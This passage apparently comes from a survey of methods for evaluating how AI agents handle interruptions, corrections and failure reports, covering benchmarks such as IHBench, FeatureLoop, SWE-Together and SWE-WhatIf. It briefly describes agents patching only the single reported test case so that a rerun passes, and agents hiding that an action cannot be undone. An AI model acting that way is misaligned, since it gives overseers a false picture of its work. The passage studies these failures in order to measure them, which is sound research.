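After the agent stops or changes course, some of its finished work may conflict with what the user now wants. Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes according to how far the agent can undo them. Each class calls for a different check:

| Class | Example | What to check after the message |
|---|---|---|
| No lasting effect | Reading a file | Nothing |
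| Reversible | Creating a file | The agent removed the file if the user no longer wants it |
| Compensable | Emailing guests the wrong venue | The agent sent a correction to the same guests |
| Irreversible | Deleting the only copy of some data | The agent told the user about the loss and deleted nothing more |

The evaluator should label the tools before the test and then inspect the files, outbox and bookings directly. Direct inspection is needed because the agent's final report may describe the new plan correctly while the old booking is still active.

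An agent should lose marks for hiding that an action can't be undone, but not for failing to undo it. *Task-State Governance* (2026) applies the same principle to interface design. Before a rollback, its interface shows which steps it can restore and marks the effects it can't automatically reverse. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability in the systems it covered, and that rollback of outside effects such as payments was rarer still.

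An agent can also undo too much. StreamBench measures this by counting the actions the agent took before the message and then discarded. Zhai and colleagues compared a full restart with a method that returns to the first action in conflict with the new request and keeps everything before it. The two methods scored about the same for quality, at 3.17 and 3.07, but the restart discarded 11.4 actions per run, compared with 0.8 for the selective method.

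In one run of the dinner task, the selective method kept eight steps and compensated for one. The full restart reached its step limit before it finished. An agent that simply carried on left the old proposal uncorrected and got the lowest possible score. With real tools, compensating for an action could be slower or fail, so these results may overstate how well both methods work.

### Voice agents that have to pick up the thread

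Interruptions are harder for an agent to handle in speech, because the user has heard only part of the agent's sentence. The agent has to deal with what she said, avoid repeating what she already heard and return to the right step of the task. *IHBench* (Tang, Salimi and colleagues, June 2026) tested this with 45 synthetic conversations from ten fields, including healthcare, banking and travel.

Each conversation follows a fixed procedure, such as verifying an identity, processing a request and confirming the changes. The script cuts the agent off mid-sentence at 428 points across all conversations. At each point, the model under test gets the conversation so far and produces the next reply. All models therefore face the same interruption, unlike in InterruptBench, where each model continues its own run.

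IHBench scores replies on two measures. *Task fulfilment* is the share of replies that a judging model prefers to GPT-4o Audio's, based on whether they move the task forward, so 50% means the two sets of replies are equally good. *Recovery quality* is the share of replies that meet all two to four criteria written for that interruption.

Among the 27 model configurations, GPT Realtime 2 on its medium reasoning setting had the highest task fulfilment, at 72.8%, but its recovery quality was only 62.4%. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning had the highest recovery quality, at 70.4%, and a task fulfilment of 58.6%. The table breaks down their recovery quality by type of interruption.

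| Interruption | Points | What a good reply does | GPT Realtime 2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | 105 | Responds to the objection and offers an alternative | 72% | 75% |
| Impatience | 84 | Skips the explanation and moves on | 52% | 58% |
| Relevant detail or question | 81 | Deals with it, then resumes | 76% | 75% |
| Change of topic | 73 | Deals with it, then returns to the task | 76% | 78% |
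| Filler ("mm-hm") | 60 | Continues the sentence where it broke off | 19% | 68% |
| Correction | 25 | Accepts the new information and resumes | 73% | 63% |

Filler accounts for most of the difference between the two models. Without those 60 points, their averages would be about 69% and 71%. Models that fail on filler tend to start the sentence again or thank the user for following along. Text agents need a similar test, because some messages sent during a run should change nothing. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a research agent, is trained on progress questions and unrelated side questions, which it should answer without abandoning its work.

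In 24 of the 26 configurations, task fulfilment fell relative to the baseline as conversations got longer. It fell faster for models with publicly available weights.

The scores are fairly trustworthy as judgments of individual replies. A second judging model ranked the configurations almost identically, and the main judge agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with one another. But the judges read only the text, so the scores don't reflect timing or tone, and a single reply can't show whether the agent would have completed the procedure.

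With only 25 points that test corrections, each model's score has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, too wide to show whether GPT Realtime 2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash handles corrections better. The users in these cases are also correcting their own mistakes, not the agent's. In one example, the agent reads back an email address and the user says that it has no hyphen. In a poor reply, the agent only accepts the new address, while in a good one it also says that it is now sending the promised summary. To test recovery from the agent's own mistakes, the script could have the user give the address correctly and the agent read it back wrongly.

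## Report failures and check that the repair is complete

In an interruption test, the evaluator writes the user's message before the run and decides when to send it. That works well for a change of plan, but nobody knows in advance which mistakes an agent will make. In another design, the evaluator runs a set of checks after each turn and reports any failure to the agent in a message from the user. In the web shop, a check for page numbers would fail on the scrolling list, and the user would write, "The product list still scrolls. I asked for numbered pages."

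The FeatureLoop benchmark (Feng et al., October 2026) is the most detailed example. It tests 12 models, all running in Claude Code, on 61 tasks from 34 public code repositories.

### From a failed check to a message

A run with failure reports goes like this:

1. The user sends an opening request, and the agent works until it ends its turn.
2. The evaluator runs the checks for every requirement the user has stated so far.
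3. If any fail, a language model describes up to two of the problems as a user would see them.
4. The agent revises the same files. It gets at most two reports per stage.
5. The evaluator checks whether the next requirement already works. If it doesn't, the user asks for it and the cycle repeats, even if something from an earlier stage is still broken.
6. After the last stage, the evaluator checks every requirement and everything that worked in the original project.

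A report might describe a command that returns the wrong result, but it never reveals the hidden tests, the reference solution or future requests. Tencent's Hy4-Preview model writes the reports for every agent.

A faulty test would make the agent try to fix a problem that doesn't exist, so much of the work went into the tests. AI agents wrote the tests and the reference solution from the same specification, in separate workspaces, without seeing each other's work. The tests for each requirement had to fail on the previous stage's reference solution and pass on every later version. Human reviewers then ran each stage themselves. Of 123 candidate tasks that ran correctly, 61 passed the full review.

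### One request, one report and one regression

In one task, the agent adds features to Excalidraw, a browser-based drawing program. The user first asks for a "Grow" menu, and then for the menu to create a new shape joined to the original by an arrow. In the third of six stages, she adds a new requirement, that the arrow reroute itself when someone drags either shape.

Suppose the agent writes the code, but the arrow stays in its old position when a shape is dragged during a check. The user reports this, and her message is now a correction because she has already asked for rerouting.

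Suppose the agent then fixes the rerouting, but its edit stops the Grow menu from creating new shapes. The problem the user reported is gone, but the stage still fails because the earlier request continues to apply. She can report this regression next.

Such damage can last for the rest of a run. In a task based on the chat program NextChat, Grok 4.6 repaired the first stage after a report, then introduced a runtime error while working on the second. The error persisted through the remaining four stages while the agent kept adding features. At the end, only one of the six requirements worked.

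### Three conditions with the same final checks

Feng and colleagues ran every task in three conditions, with the same starting code, final requirements and final checks. Each figure in the table covers 732 runs, one for each combination of model and task. (The token averages leave out seven runs that lacked token data.)

| Condition | What the user does | Successful runs | Average tokens per run |
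|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at the start | States all the requirements in one message | 40.3% | 6.9 million |
| Requests in stages | Adds requirements but reports no failures | 51.6% | 12.1 million |
| Requests and failure reports | Adds requirements and reports failures | 64.1% | 17.8 million |

Requesting the work in stages raised success by 11.3 percentage points (95% interval 6.1 to 18.6), and adding failure reports raised it by another 12.4 points (8.3 to 17.1). All 12 models improved with each change. SWE-Interact found lower scores in conversation than with a full specification, so the benefit of stages doesn't hold for every design.

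The 11.3 points don't isolate the effect of receiving the requirements gradually, because an agent that gets requests in stages also returns to the code several times, while an agent that gets everything at the start has one turn. A fourth condition, in which the user states everything at the start and then reports failures, would help to separate the effect of gradual requirements from the effect of extra turns. It would also measure *r* directly.

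Luck also affects the comparison, because each model attempted each task only once per condition. In 119 cases, a model succeeded with failure reports available and failed without them, and in 28 cases the reverse happened. But in 57 of the 119, the successful run never received a report, so the agent did better on that attempt by luck.

### Few failed stages recover fully

Agents fully repaired only 113 of 733 failed stages (15.4%, 95% interval 9.2% to 23.5%) within two corrective revisions. They made 95 of these repairs after the first report. After the second, they repaired only 18 of the 638 stages that were still failing.

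Fixing the reported problem doesn't guarantee that the other requirements are met. Agents repaired 91 of 455 failed requirements, but in 19 of those 91 cases (20.9%) another stated requirement was still unmet. Of the 642 requirements that passed once and were checked again at a later stage, 73 (11.4%) subsequently failed.

Agents were much better at adding features than at repairing them. When the user asked for something the agent couldn't have known about earlier, the first response delivered it in 77.3% of cases, while the repair rate for failed requirements was 20.0%. Part of this gap is a selection effect, since failed requirements are ones the agent has already tried and failed to meet.

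The feedback policy probably lowers the recovery rate too. Two reports with two problems each can cover at most four problems, so if a stage has five, the agent can fail to recover because of one that the user never mentioned.

Some reports led to lasting repairs. In one task, Qwen 3.8 Flash wrote a server function that worked only if the full server had started first. After one report, it moved the missing validation step into the function, and the repair was still in place at the end. But on a task in Socket.IO, a library for live web connections, GPT-6 Astra confused a worker object with the worker's process number and didn't correct this after two reports, although eight of the other 11 models completed the task.

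#### Models with the same score can differ

The table shows six of the 12 models. The recovery rates allow two revisions per stage.

| Model | Everything at the start | In stages | With failure reports | Recovery | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 68.9% | 72.1% | 12.1% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.5% | 62.3% | 70.5% | 8.5% | 85.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 37.7% | 57.4% | 70.5% | 24.6% | 83.9% |
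| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.6% | 57.4% | 70.5% | 12.1% | 98.4% |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.9% | 37.7% | 63.9% | 24.7% | 71.7% |
| Hy3 | 21.3% | 32.8% | 36.1% | 13.0% | 81.8% |
| All 12 models | 40.3% | 51.6% | 64.1% | 15.4% | 88.6% |

The two DeepSeek models finish the same number of tasks, but V4 Flash repairs more of its failures and V4.1 Flash breaks less of its own work. The difference in recovery could be due to chance, since each model had fewer than 60 failed stages. The difference in retention is less likely to be due to chance, since V4 Flash had 10 losses out of 62 and V4.1 Flash had only one.

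A small gain from failure reports can mean that an agent had less need for them or that they often didn't help it make progress. GPT-6 Astra and Hy3 both gained 3.3 points, but Astra needed reports on only 23 of the 61 tasks. Hy3 needed them on 46, and 67.1% of its responses made no measurable progress.

### How most runs can still succeed

The recovery rate of 15.4% can be far below the success rate of 64.1% because it covers only stages that went wrong. In the condition with failure reports, 369 of the 732 runs never received one, and all 369 succeeded. This is almost guaranteed, because a run without reports has normally passed the checks at every stage. Of the other 363 runs, which received at least one report, 100 succeeded, bringing the total to 469 successes, or 64.1% of all runs.

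A run's chance of success after a report was therefore 27.5%, well above the 15.4% for a stage, mainly because one fault can count several times. Earlier requirements stay in force, so if the agent never repairs a fault from the first stage, every later stage fails too.

Suppose an agent attempts a four-stage task ten times. Eight runs have no failures, and in another the agent fails one stage and repairs it. In the last run, the agent breaks something in the first stage and never fixes it, so all four stages fail. Nine of the ten runs succeed, but the agent repairs only one of the five failed stages, so its recovery rate is 20%.

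In FeatureLoop, a few difficult tasks lower the overall recovery rate. The nine TypeScript tasks, some with six stages, account for 354 of the 733 failed stages, and agents recovered only 14 of those 354 (4.0%). On the other tasks, they recovered 26.1% of failed stages. An evaluator should therefore report recovery per run as well as per stage.

The reports can have added at most 13.7 percentage points to the success rate, even if all 100 successful runs would have failed without a report. Comparing the conditions gives a similar figure of 12.4 points.

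### Agents often test the wrong thing

Feng and colleagues reviewed all 263 runs that failed despite the reports. In 198 of them (75.3%), the agent either didn't check the path the user would take or checked a substitute for it. In the web shop, for example, the agent might test the function that divides products into pages without opening the product page, which might still be running the old scrolling code. In one real case, a merge routine passed the agent's own test while the live service kept its old behaviour.

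Skipping this check looks like a major cause of failure, but the review covered only failed runs. If agents skip it just as often when they succeed, it explains much less. A fairer test would apply the same labels to a sample of successful runs.

Other evidence suggests that an agent's own tests are a poor guide to whether its work is correct. In *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark built on a framework for numerical computing, 68.6% of Claude 4.7's failed attempts passed at least 90% of the agent's own tests. Depending on the agent, between 44.1% and 65.4% of failed attempts also broke something that had worked before.

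An evaluator can check whether an agent's test detects the bug by running the test on the original, faulty code. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026) describes a harness that does this with each test the agent has just passed. If the test also passes on the faulty code, it doesn't distinguish the repair from the bug, and the harness reports this to the agent. In the web shop, a test that only checks whether products appear would pass on both the scrolling list and the numbered pages.

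The most common immediate causes of FeatureLoop's failures were incorrect behaviour (26.6%), code that wouldn't build or run (26.2%) and working code that the real interface never used (21.7%). Regressions were the primary cause in only 4.9%. In 140 of the 263 runs, the agent carried a known problem into later work.

### Check more than the reported problem

If the evaluator reruns only the test that exposed the reported failure, an agent can pass by patching that one case. *Benchmarking Code Improvement with Progressive, Adaptive, and Interactive Feedback* (2026) therefore measures whether a repair also fixes failures that the feedback didn't mention. It separately measures whether tests that passed before the repair still pass.

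The total number of passing tests can hide a regression. Suppose seven of ten tests pass before a repair and eight pass afterwards. The agent may have fixed one failure and broken nothing, or fixed all three failures and broken two features that used to work. The total is the same in both cases, so an evaluator should compare the results test by test.

### What other benchmarks do after a failure

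FeatureLoop reports a failure and lets the agent continue. Other benchmarks handle the same moment differently, which changes what their scores mean.

#### EvoCode-Bench stops the run

*EvoCode-Bench* has 26 tasks and 227 rounds, and gives every agent the same instructions in later rounds. After each round, it tests all the requirements still in force. If any test fails, the run ends and every later round scores zero. Its designers chose this rule to separate the ability to maintain working code from the ability to repair broken code, so they deliberately don't measure recovery.

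The rounds labelled "correction" introduce new requirements. The agent gets the next instruction only after passing everything so far, so a "correction" changes behaviour that was right when the agent built it.

Claude Opus 4.7 earned the highest score, 54.0% of the available credit, when it built on its own code. A round earned credit if any of four attempts reached and passed it. When each round started from a correct reference version, the model passed 76.7% of rounds with only one attempt.

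*EvoCode-Bench* also reports that agents could solve 57.0% of their failed rounds when starting from a reference version. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the agents' own code held them back, because most of the failed rounds must be ones they never reached. The calculation covers 21,234 failed rounds from 3,657 logged executions, and each execution stops at its first failure.

*FeatureArc* (2026) has the agent continue from its own code after a failed stage, without telling it that the stage failed. The final result therefore shows whether an agent can recover without a failure report, but not whether it responds to one.

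#### Asuka-Bench uses the finished website

In *Asuka-Bench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent builds a website from a short request. A second agent tests the site in a browser by clicking through it, filling in forms and comparing what happens with a hidden specification. A language model then turns the failures into feedback. The benchmark has 50 projects, each with up to three rounds of building.

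This is closer to what a user does than a test of internal code is, but many of the feedback messages aren't corrections. The specification for one online shop requires products to load as the customer scrolls and bans orders for out-of-stock items, but the opening request includes only a product list, a cart and a user system. The first feedback on stock limits therefore gives the agent new information.

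This may be why the repair rates look so much better than FeatureLoop's. Agents fixed between 35.7% and 68.7% of reported failures in the second round, depending on the model and harness. FeatureLoop's agents also did well when a message gave them new information.

GPT-5.4, since replaced by newer models, achieved the best result in the OpenHands harness. After three rounds, it passed 90.1% of the checks, weighted by difficulty, but completed only 52% of the projects. Most of the unfinished sites presumably had only a few faults left, and more feedback can remove them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed every project when Wang and colleagues gave it eight rounds.

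Feedback can also fail because the agent misunderstands it. On one social media site, the user reported that the page showed a filename instead of a thumbnail after someone selected a picture. The agent treated this as a problem with the label and never made the thumbnail work.

#### How much a report should contain

If the shop's cart is missing, every check that depends on it will fail too. Wang and colleagues skip those checks and report only the missing cart. They compared this with testing and reporting everything. In the second round, four models fixed a larger share of the reported failures when given the shorter reports, by an average of 10.5 percentage points.

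In the final results, however, three of the four models had a higher pass rate when the user reported everything. GLM-5, for example, reached 83.6% with the full reports and 76.6% with the short ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this to stricter scoring in the short version, which gives no credit for features whose foundations are missing. But they calculate that this rule lowers GLM-5's score by only 1.2 points.

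The results with full reports come from an earlier version of the study, so other differences between the versions may have affected the comparison. Even so, the comparison gives some reason to doubt that reporting fewer problems helps agents finish the job. FeatureLoop's limit of two problems per report needs the same kind of test.

### Where these users differ from people

FeatureLoop's simulated user makes its requests in a set order, never changes them after seeing the result and moves on after two failure reports. A real user might keep insisting, give up or fix the code themselves. The model that writes the reports, Hy4-Preview, is also one of the 12 agents under test, and most of the researchers work at Tencent, which makes it. They don't test whether using a different model to write the reports would change the ranking.

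She also complains only about things that a program can check. A test can confirm that a button exists and works, but not that the page feels cluttered. This may leave out many corrections, because users in SWE-chat objected especially often to interface work, and some of those objections were probably about taste.

Within the limits of the tests, her reports are more reliable than a person's. A person might overlook a broken export, blame the wrong feature or complain about something that works. But an experienced developer can often name the faulty function, information her reports never include. So it is unclear whether agents would recover more or less often with real users.

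Browser checks make more mistakes. In Wang and colleagues' study, the automated judge agreed with a human annotator on 93.35% of 3,576 judgments and disagreed on about one in 15. In some of those cases, an agent would have received an instruction to repair something that already worked. Neither benchmark includes deliberately false reports, so an evaluator has to add some to test whether an agent would question them.

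## Replay recorded sessions with a different agent

Real users object to things that no automatic check covers, and public collections now hold thousands of their objections. These are hard to reuse with a different agent because each user was responding to something a particular agent did.

Kim and colleagues use a premature commit to explain why an evaluator can't just resend a recorded session's messages to a different agent. Suppose a developer asks for a bug fix, and the recorded agent fixes the bug and commits the change at once. She writes, "Don't commit yet, I want to read it first." A new agent given the same task fixes the bug but leaves the change uncommitted. If the evaluator sends the recorded message anyway, the user is objecting to something that never happened, and the new agent may look for a commit to undo.

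The problem is older than coding agents. *Ditch the Gold Standard* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021) studied systems that answer a series of questions about a text. When a model's own answers replaced the recorded ones, 23% of the recorded questions no longer worked. In one conversation, the recorded answer named a band's first song, but the model said it couldn't answer, so the "it" in the next question, "How did it fare?", referred to nothing. Benchmarks usually avoided this by keeping the recorded answers in the history, whatever the model had said. That kept the questions valid, but the resulting scores ranked two of the four models in the opposite order from people who talked to the models directly.

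AI developers still use a version of that solution. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues cut off a recorded conversation after one of the user's messages and have a new model write the next response. OpenAI used this method on 120,000 of its employees' coding-agent sessions with GPT-5.4 to forecast how often GPT-5.5 would misbehave (*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, 2026).

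An evaluator could cut recorded sessions just after a user's correction, have a different agent write the next turn, and grade that turn. The correction would always fit the mistake before it, but the new agent would be repairing another agent's mistake, and the test would end after one response. The inherited history can also affect how agents rank. In *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026), a small study of role-playing chatbots, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked above Gemini 2.5 Pro when both continued from a well-written history, and below it when the history was poor.

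The user's messages have to adapt to the new agent's actions if it is to make and repair its own mistakes over a whole session. SWE-Together and SWE-WhatIf adapt the messages in different ways.

### SWE-Together sends recorded messages when they fit

Wu and colleagues at Meta published SWE-Together in June 2026. They started with 11,260 sessions from four public sources, including SWE-chat, and turned 109 of them (0.97%) into tasks. The selection had three stages:

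1. Fixed rules removed sessions with too few user messages, no code edits or no identifiable public repository. They also removed sessions in which the user wrote most of the final change.
2. A language model rejected sessions whose main result depended on something outside the repository, such as a deployment or a private password.
3. An agent restored the repository to its state at the start of the session, worked out how to run it, and wrote tests and instructions for a simulated user.

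The instructions describe what the recorded user wanted, what she wrote and what prompted each message. After each of the new agent's turns, the simulated user reads a summary of the work and chooses one of five actions:

- *NO-OP*: stay silent and let the agent continue, which is the default.
- *QUESTION*: ask for clarification.
- *REDIRECT*: steer the agent away from an unproductive path.
- *NEW-REQUIREMENT*: make a follow-up request.
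- *CHECK-EXTERNAL*: ask the agent to look at something outside the conversation.

In the commit example, the simulated user should redirect an agent that commits early and stay silent with one that waits. Staying silent doesn't use up a recorded message, so the simulated user can still send it later, but the messages must be sent in their original order.

#### Grading against a frozen list

Before any agent attempts a task, a language model writes a weighted list of goals that describe what the program should do. A judging agent later inspects the finished repository, runs checks and marks each goal as met or unmet. The list is the same for every agent, so the judge can't adjust the criteria to fit a particular solution. Wu and colleagues don't rely on tests alone, because tests can reject a valid alternative or miss a requirement that the user added later.

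Wu and colleagues could extract 93 of the recorded solutions, and the grading is strict enough that only 73 of them (78%) pass. About 35% of the goals that the solutions miss concern the process, such as explaining a change to the user, which a code change cannot show. Some of the solutions are also incomplete or wrong. An agent's pass rate is therefore easier to interpret when compared with 78% than with 100%.

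#### Seven models

Each model attempted every task twice in the same harness. The last column of the table is the average number of corrections divided by the share of runs that failed. This ratio is not from the study.

| Model | Runs passed | Corrections per run | Corrections ÷ share failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 1.38 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 1.59 | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 1.59 | 3.8 |
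| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 1.53 | 3.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 1.54 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 1.76 | 3.4 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 2.17 | 3.6 |

Newer models haven't scored much higher. When Kim and colleagues checked the benchmark's leaderboard in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had passed 61.5% of its runs.

The pass rate and the number of corrections are strongly inversely correlated (−0.92), partly because of the design. The simulated user steps in when the work needs correcting, so an agent that leaves things broken gets more corrections regardless of how well it responds to them.

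The last column gives a rough idea of how much of the correlation is built in. If corrections simply followed failures, the ratio would be the same for every model, and it stays between 3.2 and 3.8 with no clear trend. The correction count therefore adds little information about these models beyond their failure rates. The correlation is still a useful check on the simulated user. She sends her messages before the judge grades the final work, so the correlation suggests that her objections follow real faults.

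The correlation is also based on only seven models. By the standard formula, its 95% interval runs from about −0.54 to −0.99. Even this wide interval assumes the models are independent, although two are Claude models and two are GLM models. Without MiniMax-2.7, the correlation is about −0.81 and the interval stretches almost to zero. Both GLM models passed fewer runs than GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 but needed slightly fewer corrections.

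#### How faithful is the simulated user?

The simulated user in SWE-Together can't interrupt a turn, edit a file or see the program's interface. If the recorded developer pressed Esc at the first wrong edit, the simulated user still has to wait until the agent finishes its turn, and by then there may be much more to undo. The benchmark therefore can't test how an agent handles an interruption, even when the original session contained one.

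Within those limits, people found the simulated user convincing. Four annotators compared pairs of sessions, one with the real user and one with the simulated user, and mistook the simulated user for the real one in 46% of 312 judgments, where guessing would give 50%. But when Kim and colleagues later had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, compare whole sessions, it could tell SWE-Together's simulated user from the real one almost every time.

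Wu and colleagues also measure how much of the original user's intent the simulated messages cover. The score is between 0.68 and 0.72 for all seven models, which they take as evidence that the models faced comparable users. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. They gave simulated users ten kinds of defect and checked which ones existing measures detected. SWE-Together's measures detected six, but missed a user instructed to favour one agent and a user who pursued a different goal.

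They also found a goal change in a replay they hadn't damaged. The real user wanted a YouTube channel about alternate history, but the simulated user chose one about internet mysteries. SWE-Together's measure of intent recall still gave the replay a perfect 1.00, so a stable coverage score is weak evidence that the simulated user treated every agent alike.

### SWE-WhatIf records why the user objected

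In SWE-WhatIf (November 2026), Kim and colleagues replace the script of messages with a model of the user's reasons. It has three parts:

- An *intent* is an outcome or a piece of information that the user wanted.
- *Criteria* define what the agent has to do to satisfy the intent.
- *Conditions* describe what led the user to raise the intent or drop it.

For the premature commit, one criterion might be that the agent commits nothing until the user has read the change. The new agent gets an objection only if it commits too early, which may happen at a different point than in the recorded session.

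Three agents, all running on Claude Opus 5.5, draft, review and revise the model of each session. They may require a particular technique only if the user asked for it or explicitly accepted it, so a new agent can solve the problem in its own way. The median session has six user messages, which become five intents with ten criteria.

#### One replay, step by step

In one recorded session, a user wanted a small change to a command-line tool. When someone typed an argument without one of the flags that say what it refers to, the tool should print its help text. The session yields four intents:

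| What the user wants | When she can ask for it |
|---|---|
| The tool prints its help text in this case and otherwise behaves as before | In the opening request |
| The change is on a new branch | At any time |
| The agent reviews the change and gives a verdict | Once the help text works |
| The tool also prints a hint explaining why the help text appears, if this is a small change | Only if a review suggests it |

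After each turn, a language model judges which criteria the agent has met and which conditions now hold. Ordinary code then updates the list of things the user can ask for. The language model chooses what to raise and writes the message in the recorded user's style.

The new agent's first attempt also printed the help text when a flag was present, so the simulated user asked it to fix that. The user then told it to run the project's review command. The agent couldn't run it, a failure that had not occurred in the recording, so the user asked it to review the change itself. The agent approved the change without suggesting a hint, and the user never asked for one. In another replay, the same agent suggested an explanatory message in its review, and the user requested it.

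#### Three tests

Kim and colleagues tested the simulated user on 89 sessions, 65 from SWE-Together and 24 from a newer release of SWE-chat. They compared it with SWE-Together's user, SWE-Interact's nitpicker and a plain user that had only a list of goals. GPT-5.6 Luna played all four users.

*Replication* measures how closely the simulator's replies match the real user's. At each user reply in a recording, the simulator gets the conversation so far and writes its own reply. A judging model rates how similar the two replies are in content and style, and Kim and colleagues convert the rating to a 0–100 scale. They also tested a version with three replies in a row, and the table reports the average of the two versions.

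*Robustness* repeats this after a language model has reworded the session and merged some of the user's messages. The score should stay about the same if the simulator doesn't depend on the exact wording.

*Adaptation* is the most relevant to the mismatch between old messages and new agents. A recording can't show how the user would have reacted to a different agent, but it does show which actions she criticised. Kim and colleagues therefore ran two versions of the same agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5, telling one to repeat those actions and the other to avoid them. For example, if the recorded agent had committed every staged change without asking, the first version would always do so, while the second would check with the user. The second version should meet more goals, need fewer messages or both.

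| Simulated user | Replication | Robustness | Win rate of the careful agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list of goals | 25.6 | 25.2 | 55.1% |
| SWE-Interact | 33.2 | 33.1 | 50.6% |
| SWE-Together | 45.9 | 44.7 | 55.6% |
| SWE-WhatIf | 49.1 | 45.1 | 66.3% |

With SWE-WhatIf's user, the careful agent did better on 52 tasks and worse on 23, which is very unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.001). The 55.6% with SWE-Together's user could easily be chance (*p* = 0.31). The plain user and the nitpicker had SWE-WhatIf's own intents and criteria, so those alone aren't enough to produce the result, and the simulator also needs information about when to raise them.

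The replication scores are modest. Even SWE-Together's simulated user, whose instructions contain the real messages word for word, scores below 50. A simulator could repeat the recording perfectly and still be useless with an agent that behaves differently, so copying the recording is not the main purpose.

The adaptation result is more convincing, but it has weaknesses. Kim and colleagues tested the simulators against a 50% win rate and not against each other, so some of the 10.7-point lead over SWE-Together may be luck. How high the win rate should be is also unclear, because a careful agent can avoid the criticised action and then fail for another reason. Even a perfect copy of the user might therefore score well below 100%. The test also covers only agents that repeat or avoid an old mistake, not agents that make a new one.

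#### How the simulated users go wrong

Kim and colleagues identified four kinds of error and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 label them in 178 replays per simulator. Its labels agreed fairly well with one researcher's. The table shows the share of replays with at least one such error.

| Error | Plain list of goals | SWE-Interact | SWE-Together | SWE-WhatIf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Premature*: asks for something before the real user did | 77.5% | 53.4% | 12.9% | 33.1% |
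| *Extra*: asks for work the real user never wanted | 64.0% | 70.2% | 44.9% | 52.2% |
| *Passive*: lets the agent carry on where the real user stepped in, or keeps going after she stopped | 1.7% | 3.4% | 96.1% | 5.6% |
| *Omitted*: leaves out a request that still applies | 18.5% | 23.6% | 35.4% | 21.3% |

When the new agent departed from the recorded session, the user in SWE-Together often had no suitable message, so the user accepted the work or told the agent to continue. This probably explains why the user barely distinguished the careful agent from the careless one. For the same reason, SWE-Together's correction counts may be too low for agents that make unusual mistakes.

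The 96.1% figure overstates the problem, because silence is the default in SWE-Together and a single passive turn is enough for a replay to count. SWE-WhatIf's user has the opposite fault, asking for something extra, such as another run of the checks, in about half of the replays. This makes an agent seem more demanding to work with than it was.

### What the replays say about agents

Kim and colleagues used the simulator to rank five models on 58 tasks, with one attempt each. Claude Opus 5.5 came first, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Kimi K3. The two Claude models met almost the same share of goals (65.3% and 65.1%), but Opus needed slightly fewer messages.

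SWE-WhatIf's ranking of five models had a correlation of 0.80 with the ranking from Agent Arena, a leaderboard based on real users' sessions, while SWE-Together's had 0.60. Five models form only ten pairs, and SWE-WhatIf ordered one pair differently from Agent Arena, while SWE-Together ordered two differently. That difference is too small to show which benchmark better reflects real users.

The ranking also changed with the kind of session. In 23 tasks, the user had at least one request that she would make only if something specific happened, such as a failed test. Sonnet 5.5 ranked first on these tasks and GPT-6 Sol fourth. Their positions were reversed on the other 35 tasks. Kim and colleagues suggest that the Claude models are better at handling requests that come up during the work. This is plausible, since Sonnet met 55.1% of the goals on the 23 tasks and Sol only 46.6%, but a single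 attempt at so few tasks isn't enough to confirm it.

#### Developers who replayed their own sessions

In a separate study, 16 people who use coding agents each provided one of their own sessions. They first predicted how three named agents would rank. They then read replays of up to three turns per agent, without knowing which agent was which, and ranked the agents again. Fourteen people changed their ranking, and ten changed their first choice.

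These numbers are less impressive than they look. There are six ways to rank three agents, so if the second ranking were unrelated to the first, about 13 of the 16 people would change their ranking and about 11 would change their first choice. People's expectations were evidently a poor guide to what they preferred in the replays. But the study can't show whether the new rankings were better or whether three turns were too few to judge by.

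The most common lesson, which 12 people reported, was that a smaller and cheaper model was good enough for their session. The set-up may have favoured that conclusion, because the agents worked in partly reconstructed projects with no network access or installed dependencies, which may have reduced a stronger model's advantage.

The study is more informative about the simulated users, because each participant judged a simulated version of themselves. Participants marked 49% of the simulated replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. Five found their simulated selves too formal or wordy, and three said theirs kept insisting on something they would have let go.

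### What replay keeps and what it leaves out

A replay keeps a real request, the real state of the project and a record of what one person cared about. The new agent also makes its own mistakes, so the evaluator doesn't have to plant any. Invented tasks rarely have all of these features.

SWE-WhatIf also records most of the data needed to calculate a recovery rate. It tracks when a criterion is unmet, whether the user has raised it, whether the agent later meets it and whether a later edit breaks it. Its published score uses only the goals met at the end and the number of messages, but an evaluator could calculate *r* and retention from the same logs. A separate verifier should confirm the repairs, because the model that judges the criteria also plays the user.

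The recording limits what the simulated user can object to. If a new agent fills the code with comments and the recorded user never reacted to comments, SWE-WhatIf's simulated user ignores them. The simulated user would also ignore a new kind of mistake unless it broke one of the recorded criteria. These criteria therefore cover the recorded agent's typical faults better than a new agent's, which could make the new agent look better than it is. The user model also treats silence as acceptance, although some people put up with work they dislike.

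A session that went badly can distort the replay in the other direction. Zhou and colleagues describe simulated users who take on the original user's frustration as a permanent trait and keep criticising the new agent even after it has done what they asked. SWE-Together's correction count detected this defect when Zhou and colleagues introduced it deliberately.

The choice of sessions is a bigger limitation. SWE-Together removes sessions in which the user wrote most of the final change, so it probably drops many where a correction failed and the user took over. Kim and colleagues keep only sessions with at least one objection, so they leave out those where the agent got everything right. Neither set can show how often corrections succeed in everyday use.

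Both benchmarks also require tasks that a new agent can redo from the repository alone. This rules out most deployments, live services and private projects, where a mistake may be hardest to undo. The simulated users work from text, so they are poorly suited to judging how a page looks.

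## Simulate the user and check the simulation against people

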